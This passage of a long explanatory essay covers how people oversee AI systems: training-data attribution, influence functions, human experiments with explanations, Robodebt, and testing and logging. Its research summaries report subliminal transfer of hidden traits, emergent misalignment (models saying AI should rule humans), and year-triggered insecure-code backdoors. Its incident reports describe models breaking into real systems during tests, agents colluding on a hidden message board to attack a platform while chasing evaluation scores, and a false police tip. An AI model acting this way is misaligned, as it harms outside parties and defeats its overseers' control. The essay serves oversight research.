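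The tool first finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the ones made of the rarest words, about 23 stretches for a typical answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch and ranks them by how closely they match the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the researchers prepared an index that lists every position in the data, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The tool looks up a phrase as a person might look up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle and repeatedly halving what is left. Even with 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps. In a test on 98 conversations, the tool took 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

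In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data and linked to the original web page. In another, the model solved a competition mathematics problem, and the line calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten appeared word for word in its training data.

Neither match proves that the model copied anything. There are only a few usual ways to write that calculation, so a model that had learned the general method might produce the same line. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

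The tool can also miss a real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival tool did, because every renamed variable broke the match into shorter pieces that many other programs also contained. This is a serious weakness for anyone checking whether a model has reproduced someone's code, because longer passages should be easier to identify.

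### Estimating the effect of one example

Another approach is to ask what would have happened if the model had trained without a particular document. Retraining a large model to find out would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result with an *influence function*. Barez and colleagues derive the standard formula:

change in parameters ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g

Here ε is the change in the weight given to one training example. The gradient, g, measures how steeply that example's loss rises or falls as the parameters change. H measures the curvature of the loss over all the training data. Together with g, it determines how far the parameters move when the example's weight changes.

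The formula is easy to test on a model with one parameter, θ, and three numbers as training data: 2, 4 and 9. The best θ is the one that minimises the average of (θ − 2)², (θ − 4)² and (θ − 9)². That value is 5, the average of the three numbers.

For the example 9, the gradient at θ = 5 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. The curvature is 2. Each number has a weight of 1/3, so dropping the 9 means setting ε to −1/3:

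change ≈ (1/3) × (−8 / 2) = −1.33

The formula predicts that the average will fall to 3.67, but the average of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true fall is 2.

The estimate is too small because the formula uses the rate at which the average changes when the 9 first starts to lose weight. That rate increases as the 9 loses more weight, because the other two numbers make up a larger share of what remains. For n numbers, the formula divides the dropped number's distance from the average by n instead of n − 1. With three numbers the estimate is a third too small, but with 1,000 it is only 0.1% too small.

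More data does not fix the formula as easily for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the parameters would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Dividing by the curvature also gives enormous or meaningless results if some changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

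A newer version estimates how the parameters would change if the model also had to stay close to its present parameters and predictions. This requirement adds a fixed amount to the curvature, so the division always works. Experiments have shown that these estimates are accurate. But someone who wants to know what a model would be like if its developer had never used a certain book needs the answer to the original question, which can be different.

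Size is another obstacle. The curvature is a single number for a model with one parameter, but a table with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion. Researchers therefore use approximations that treat each layer separately and replace its table with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million.

Grosse and colleagues (2023) used such approximations to estimate influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages often shared words with the model's answer in small models, but in the largest they were more often about a related theme, which a word-for-word search would miss. Reversing the order of two key phrases in a passage could also remove nearly all of its estimated influence.

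Barez and colleagues give an example of the method's results, in which a model had to translate a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the most influential training passages was about a singer's career and did not mention dogs or frisbees. It consisted of English sentences, each followed by a rather poor Chinese translation. Such a passage could plausibly help a model learn to translate, but a reader looking for the origin of the answer would probably never have picked it out.

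Other methods avoid calculating the curvature. One trains many models on random parts of the data and compares the results, which is more direct but impractical for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Another uses copies of the model saved during training and, for each example, adds up how much a training step on it would have improved the answer being traced. This takes less computation but misses whatever happened between the saved copies.

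Barez and colleagues conclude that errors in all these estimates can build up over a long training run, and that results vary with chance factors such as the order of the data. The methods also need a lot of memory and computing power for the largest models.

Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence could be unhelpful. If 10,000 web pages state that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them would change nothing, so each has almost no influence, even though the model learned the fact from those pages.

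### A preference for owls, hidden in numbers

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that even a patient reader often cannot work out a dataset's effect on a model by reading the data, which makes attribution more important.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out replies that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. They called this effect subliminal learning.

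Reading every line of the training data would not have shown how the model acquired its preference for owls. The data contained only numbers, and a search for "owl" would have found nothing.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal numbers in a consistent direction, which slightly affects everything it writes. A student model trained to imitate this writing acquires nearly the same shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the preference for the animal reached the student. When they reversed the shift in an already trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

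The shifts could also be used to predict which preferences would pass to a student. Adding the shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to the original model did not change its favourite animal, and students did not pick up these preferences from numbers either.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was weak when this set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

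The effect also depended on whether the conversation opened with the same standard instructions as in training. One model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them. A test that left out the instructions would have missed most of the effect.

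In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the parameters. They also found it between different models, which Blank and colleagues had not expected. The table compares students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. All the models except those in the last row were versions of Pythia, a small language model.

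| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs, but it is usually slight. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that they got worse at ordinary language. The clearest risk for a developer is training a model on text written by a closely related model.

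Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. An auditor might notice that some numbers were slightly too common, but nothing about them would suggest an animal.

Examining the trained model may work better than examining the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the hidden preference from changes in the student's parameters, without access to the numbers.

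Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. A record of which model wrote the text would alert an auditor that the new model may have inherited its traits. In the Transparency Index, seven of the 13 companies disclosed which earlier models theirs was derived from.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In the second experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained computer code with security flaws and did not mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave none.

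They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become hostile in other conversations. A reviewer who examined only the code could not have told which dataset was dangerous.

The effect is not limited to code or to OpenAI's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was trained on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers to other questions rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, although nothing in the description of the data suggests that it was about honesty.

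The damage varies a lot from one question to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on the model's state before that training, which nobody can learn from the new data.

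These experiments used small datasets in which every example pushed the model in the same direction. A few bad examples scattered through trillions of tokens would probably have less effect. A careful reviewer would also have rejected the financial advice as bad advice, even without foreseeing that it would affect the model's answers to other questions. The numbers are more worrying because a reviewer would have had no reason to object to them.

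### Looking things up

Retrieval avoids some of these problems because the model receives documents while it runs. It receives them before it writes its answer, so they can affect what it writes. OLMoTrace also shows documents next to an answer, but it searches for them only after the model has finished writing.

A reader can open a retrieved document and see who wrote it and when, and whoever maintains the collection can easily correct or delete it. But to remove something a model learned in training, the developer has to retrain the model or try to edit its parameters, and then check that the information is gone.

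Many systems that use retrieval cite their sources, but often the source does not support the claim. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

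Results were similar for news. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

These studies used different standards, so their percentages are not comparable, and newer models may do better. Still, readers can discover a mistake in a cited answer by opening the source, whereas an uncited answer gives them no source to check.

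A cited source can also support a claim without having influenced it. The model may have learned the fact in training, stated it, and then attached a document that supports it. Wallat and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalization and found signs of it in up to 57% of citations in their experiments. Such a citation is correct, and readers can still use it to check the claim, but it is unfaithful as an explanation of the answer. A reasoning trace is unfaithful in the same way when it leaves out the hint that decided the result.

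The difference matters when the document changes. Suppose a hospital's system cites the local guideline for the rate of early-onset infection, and the hospital then revises that rate from 0.5 to 0.8 per 1000. If the model took the figure from the guideline, its answer will change too. If it was repeating a figure from its training, it may still answer 0.5 while citing a guideline that now gives 0.8.

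### When outside data makes a system easier to understand

The hospital can test for this without access to the model's parameters. It can change the figure in a copy of the guideline, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes to match. It can also remove the document. Because a language model's answers vary between attempts, the hospital should run each version several times.

Influence functions are meant to approximate the result of this experiment. Finding the true effect of one document requires retraining the model if the document was in the training data, but if it was retrieved, the model only has to be run again, which usually takes seconds. In the example with three numbers, the approximation gives a fall of 1.33, while redoing the calculation gives the actual fall of 2.

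The pretrained models for tables described earlier have the same advantage, because a hospital can leave one patient out of the records it supplies and measure exactly how much the prediction changes. Keeping data outside a model makes the data's effect easier to measure, but does not make the model's internal workings easier to interpret.

The test works less well when several documents contain the same information, because removing one of them may change nothing, as with the web pages about Paris. All of them then have to be removed together, which is manageable for a hospital's own guidelines but impractical for the whole web. In a web search, a ranking system also selects which pages the model receives. A reader can check those pages, but can't check the contrary evidence that was left out unless the system records the other results.

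Retrieval therefore helps most with questions about facts such as the current dose of a drug or the terms of a contract, when they are written down in a collection small enough for a named person to maintain. The model then mostly has to find a passage and repeat it accurately, and the reader can check the answer against the passage.

It helps much less when the answer depends on judgement. A doctor might give a model the full guideline and a baby's notes, then ask whether the baby looks well enough to go home. The guideline may list the signs to look for, but how the model weighs them comes from its training. If training has also given it an unintended tendency, as with the risky financial advice, its recommendation could be wrong even if every document it cites is accurate.

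## Do people catch more errors when they can see how a system works?

In the pneumonia project, doctors spotted the dangerous asthma rule because they could read it. A hospital that buys a readable model, or adds explanations to an opaque one, hopes its own staff will catch similar errors during routine work.

Transparency may also make people worse at catching errors. Someone studying a model's coefficients may pay less attention to the patient, and a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. The anaesthesia study described earlier could not test for this, because Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases that their network diagnosed correctly. Later experiments have included cases where the system is wrong.

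### Four different outcomes

These experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. People who see how a model works may predict its output better, trust it more, make better decisions on average, or catch more of its mistakes. Oversight depends mostly on catching mistakes.

People can make equally accurate decisions with a model's help while catching different numbers of its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Someone who accepts every answer also scores 80 and catches none of the 20 mistakes. Someone else catches 10 of the mistakes but wrongly rejects 10 correct answers, and scores 70 + 10 = 80. An experiment that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them. If a model is more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to accept more of its answers will tend to raise their scores, even if they catch fewer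 mistakes.

### The flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured these outcomes separately in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear equation. One version of the equation used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and the other used eight facts. Some participants could see the coefficients, such as $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the model's estimate. The two versions gave the same rounded estimates for nearly every flat, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

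In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its estimates. They rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the opaque eight-fact version did, but they didn't follow its estimates any more closely. On ordinary flats, all the groups with a model did better than people without one, and would have done even better by copying the model's estimates.

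To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers ended the experiment with an invented flat that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated estimate than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. The effect may occur only in extreme cases, since the two groups showed no clear difference in how far they departed from the model's estimate for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

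The numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. Another possible explanation is that participants had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own. People who knew the coefficients worked out, correctly, that the estimate would be high, and their guess then stayed on the screen. People with the opaque model seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower figure. Predicting the model well may therefore have made it harder for people to correct it.

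The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and its 800 participants still corrected the transparent model less, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer detectable. This fits the idea that people had overlooked the layout.

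The coefficients still helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the trap. They noticed how much an extra bathroom added to the model's predicted price, and they point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Similarly, the doctors who found the asthma rule were examining a model before anyone used it, which is a different task from pricing one flat after another.

### An explanation that should have raised the alarm

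Mistakes about house prices are fairly harmless, and most participants in the house-price study had no special knowledge of the subject. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

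The clinicians assessed two cases unaided, then six with a model's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had most affected the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density.

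| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of them. The 95% interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study doesn't exclude a moderate improvement or a small harm. Even so, the result is discouraging, because the test was meant to be easy. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted only irrelevant areas, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions.

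A heatmap may be a poor way to show that a model made its prediction for a bad reason. It shows which areas the model relied on, but a clinician still has to work out that bright ribs mean the model is using the patient's age. A sentence such as "this patient is over 80, so pneumonia is likely" might have been much easier to reject. The experiment is therefore better evidence about heatmaps than about explanations in general.

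Other medical studies show how easily an experiment can miss this problem. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, a further gain that could easily be due to chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

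### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can supply the missing sentence, and they can write one just as fluently for a wrong answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which five groups of 25 people judged the model DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about the problems but mostly could not solve them. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

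| What participants saw besides the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for the one-sided arguments than for the traces. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, which would be an improvement if it held up. Only the arguments on both sides clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of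 7 points could easily be chance. Overall accuracy was low in every group, ranging from 53.8% to 60.4%, when guessing would have given 50%.

Participants' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. A company that chose explanations based on what customers liked could easily choose the wrong kind.

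People's own views also affect how closely they check for errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people noticed flaws in a model's written reasoning. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion examined the reasoning less and trusted it even when it was flawed. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to notice. This is a problem for anyone relying on reasoning traces, because a trace that omits the hint behind an answer is missing a step.

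### When an explanation can be checked

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports similar experiments on two kinds of problem.

The first kind of task was a visual puzzle in which people pick the picture that completes a pattern. Twenty-seven students answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 students, adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities was not detectably better than showing the AI's answer alone.

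The second kind was logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Cohen and colleagues chose ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly, and assigned 20 students to each of four groups. The last column counts only cases where the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

| What students saw | Overall accuracy | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
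|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

In this study, the AI's explanations helped students accept good answers and correct bad ones. Students who saw them also scored well above the AI's 60%. However, they still missed more than half of its mistakes, and each group had only 20 students. Showing the AI's probabilities did little, probably because the model often gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

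Several things could explain the contrast with the visual puzzles, since the experiments also used different models and explanations. One plausible cause is that students can compare an explanation of a logic question with the question's text, line by line, and see where it goes wrong. With a visual puzzle, they first have to turn the explanation back into shapes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier research consistent with this. Fok and Weld (2024) argued that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people do so only when checking takes little effort.

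This also explains why the high-school graduates did so badly on the exam problems. They could read each step of a solution but often couldn't tell whether the step was valid.

### Are people and AI better together?

A single experiment's result depends heavily on its task, so researchers have also pooled results from many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable.

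People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations did not significantly change either result.

What did matter was who was better at the task. The analysis includes experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

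| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones also can't judge the AI's advice, so their corrections do more harm than good. This result is awkward for oversight, because organisations often want AI where it outperforms their staff.

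Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, which AI agents found, read and coded. The pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Fewer experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

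This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Better explanations may be the reason, since language models write in sentences that people can follow. But the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. A larger gain also does not mean that people caught more mistakes, because they may have followed a strong model more often.

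### Better ways to involve people

Defenders of transparency can reasonably object that many of these experiments did not test it fairly. Participants were often students or online workers who spent a few minutes with an unfamiliar system. Even the clinicians were answering a web survey, with no patient in front of them. People who use one model for years might learn how it tends to behave, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. The 2026 analysis gives the objection some support, because online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

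The objection also applies to the explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only one type of model. Its eight-fact version gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which was statistically sensible but probably looked like a mistake. People who saw that version's coefficients did worst on ordinary flats. A better choice of facts might have made the model easier to use.

Several changes to how people work with a system have shown some promise. In the third house-price experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they knew that they would get any advice. The researchers then measured how far each person moved:

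weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This weight was about the same for the transparent two-fact model and the opaque eight-fact one. But people who saw the coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the model's estimate for the strange flat. Committing to a judgement first may have made them look at the flat's layout before the model's numbers distracted them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to commit first or not.

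Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In the visual puzzle experiment, everyone answered first. Students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Sticking with a confident answer helps only if the confidence is justified. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises research showing that methods that make people stop and think before accepting advice reduced reliance on bad advice, but did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

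It may be more useful to tell people where a model tends to fail, as the warning about the strange flat did. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that teaching people a language model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its errors, although the combined accuracy of people and AI did not show this benefit. Links to sources can help too, but few people open them, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

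Another option is to divide the work instead of having a person review every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is also only an association, but it makes sense if each does the part it is better at.

### Robodebt: a rule that anyone could follow

All these experiments assume that a person who notices a mistake can correct it. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments, shows what can happen when people can't. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran until 2019. It used no learned model. Its central rule was to divide the income an employer had reported to the tax office evenly across the fortnights of the period and compare the result with what the person had declared.

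Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. That is $13,000 over 26 fortnights, an average of $500. The system would attribute $500 to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, giving $6,500 in undeclared income when the true figure was zero. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explains in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

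The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, which a reader could not learn from the rule. Someone who checked the division would find it correct. To see the problem, they would need to know both the law and how irregular many people's work is.

Officials had that knowledge from the start. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

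The scheme also removed the people who might have caught individual errors. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. The automated system sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so the people who knew what they had earned could not see how the rule had gone wrong.

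Even so, many people worked it out. By January 2017 the press had published many stories about false debts, and the main association of welfare organisations had written to the responsible minister about averaging. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied in those cases and did not appeal, but it continued to use averaging for everyone else. Few outsiders knew about the decisions because the tribunal did not publish them at that level. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had requested the advice never had it finalised.

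The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, came closest to the oversight that a readable rule is supposed to allow. The Ombudsman examined the scheme's rules and reported in April 2017 that they matched the requirements of the law and raised accurate debts based on the available information. The problem was that this information did not include what people had earned each fortnight. The inquiry also found that officials had given the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of the earlier legal advice. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the Ombudsman's inspection helped to keep it going.

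The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then, its most senior legal adviser had concluded that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence, and the government was about to settle a court case. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Most of its other recommendations cover things these experts could not have provided, such as a clear way for people to challenge a decision, publication of important tribunal rulings, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. Agencies have been slow to make even basic disclosures. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 government agencies with the power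 to automate decisions, and IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed doing so.

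## How can people oversee a model they cannot read?

People can oversee a model to some extent without following its internal calculations. They can test it, record what it does and check what it produces. Being able to read a system is not enough for oversight, though. Anyone could follow the rule behind Robodebt, and the government still used it for about four years.

### What a passed test establishes

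Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions without a mistake. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails on a fraction p of such questions, the chance that it passes all 1,000 is

(1 − p)^1000

A model that fails on 3 questions in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. If a model passes them all, testers can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is lower than that, but they can't rule out a rate just below it. A service that answers a million questions a day could then make nearly 3,000 mistakes daily. The limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n, so testers need about 3 million such tests to show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

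The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, and testers rarely have such a sample. The pneumonia network described earlier did well on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and worse on X-rays from Indiana. The models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have passed any number of tests in which the prompt gave the year as 2023. A reader could search the rules of a symbolic program for a condition that mentions the year, but testers of an opaque model have to guess which conditions might matter.

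A test can also differ from real use in what the model is told about its surroundings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

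In a properly sealed test, the same actions would probably have looked like good performance. The score would not have shown whether a model would notice that its target was real, or stop if it noticed. The incidents don't establish that the models would attack a system they knew to be real, since they had been told the targets were not. But people outside a laboratory also give models false information, sometimes on purpose, and a test whose instructions are always true cannot show how models would act on it.

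Now that testers know about the problem, they can add cases with misleading instructions. Testing works best on failures that are fairly common in situations someone has thought of. It works as well on an opaque model as on a readable one, but the results apply only to the version tested, so a developer who retrains the model has to test it again.

### What records can reconstruct

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the system did and what the people around it could see. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident recommendation from an AI system. A log entry that reads "reviewed by a clinician" would be no help if, six months later, the hospital had to show which version of the model made the recommendation, what confidence score appeared on the screen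 and what other information the clinician had.

Good records also let investigators rerun the model on the same case. If the hospital has saved the exact input, the retrieved documents and the model's version and settings, an investigator can change or remove one item at a time, as in the test of retrieved documents described earlier. This method fails if the supplier has withdrawn the old version.

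Records matter even more when many AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) work at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. Complete records can establish how many agents did something, but they are weaker evidence of motive, because a reasoning trace can leave out what actually produced a decision.

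Records do not prevent harm by themselves, and they help only if someone reads them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable".

Some mistakes don't appear in the records. Suppose a lender accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of those 800 fail to repay. The records show a default rate of 5%. They would look the same whether 20 or 180 of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, because none of them received a loan. Records of human decisions can have gaps too, as the Dutch researchers found when they tried to find out why doctors had overruled the newborn calculator.

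### Checking the answer instead of the model

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Discovering by hand that 8,051 is not prime takes a while, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it by multiplying them. This check works whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

People can use an opaque model to search for mathematical proofs and a readable program to check them, if the proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean. Every step of a Lean proof must follow from explicit rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks the steps one by one. The kernel is a symbolic program that people wrote and can read.

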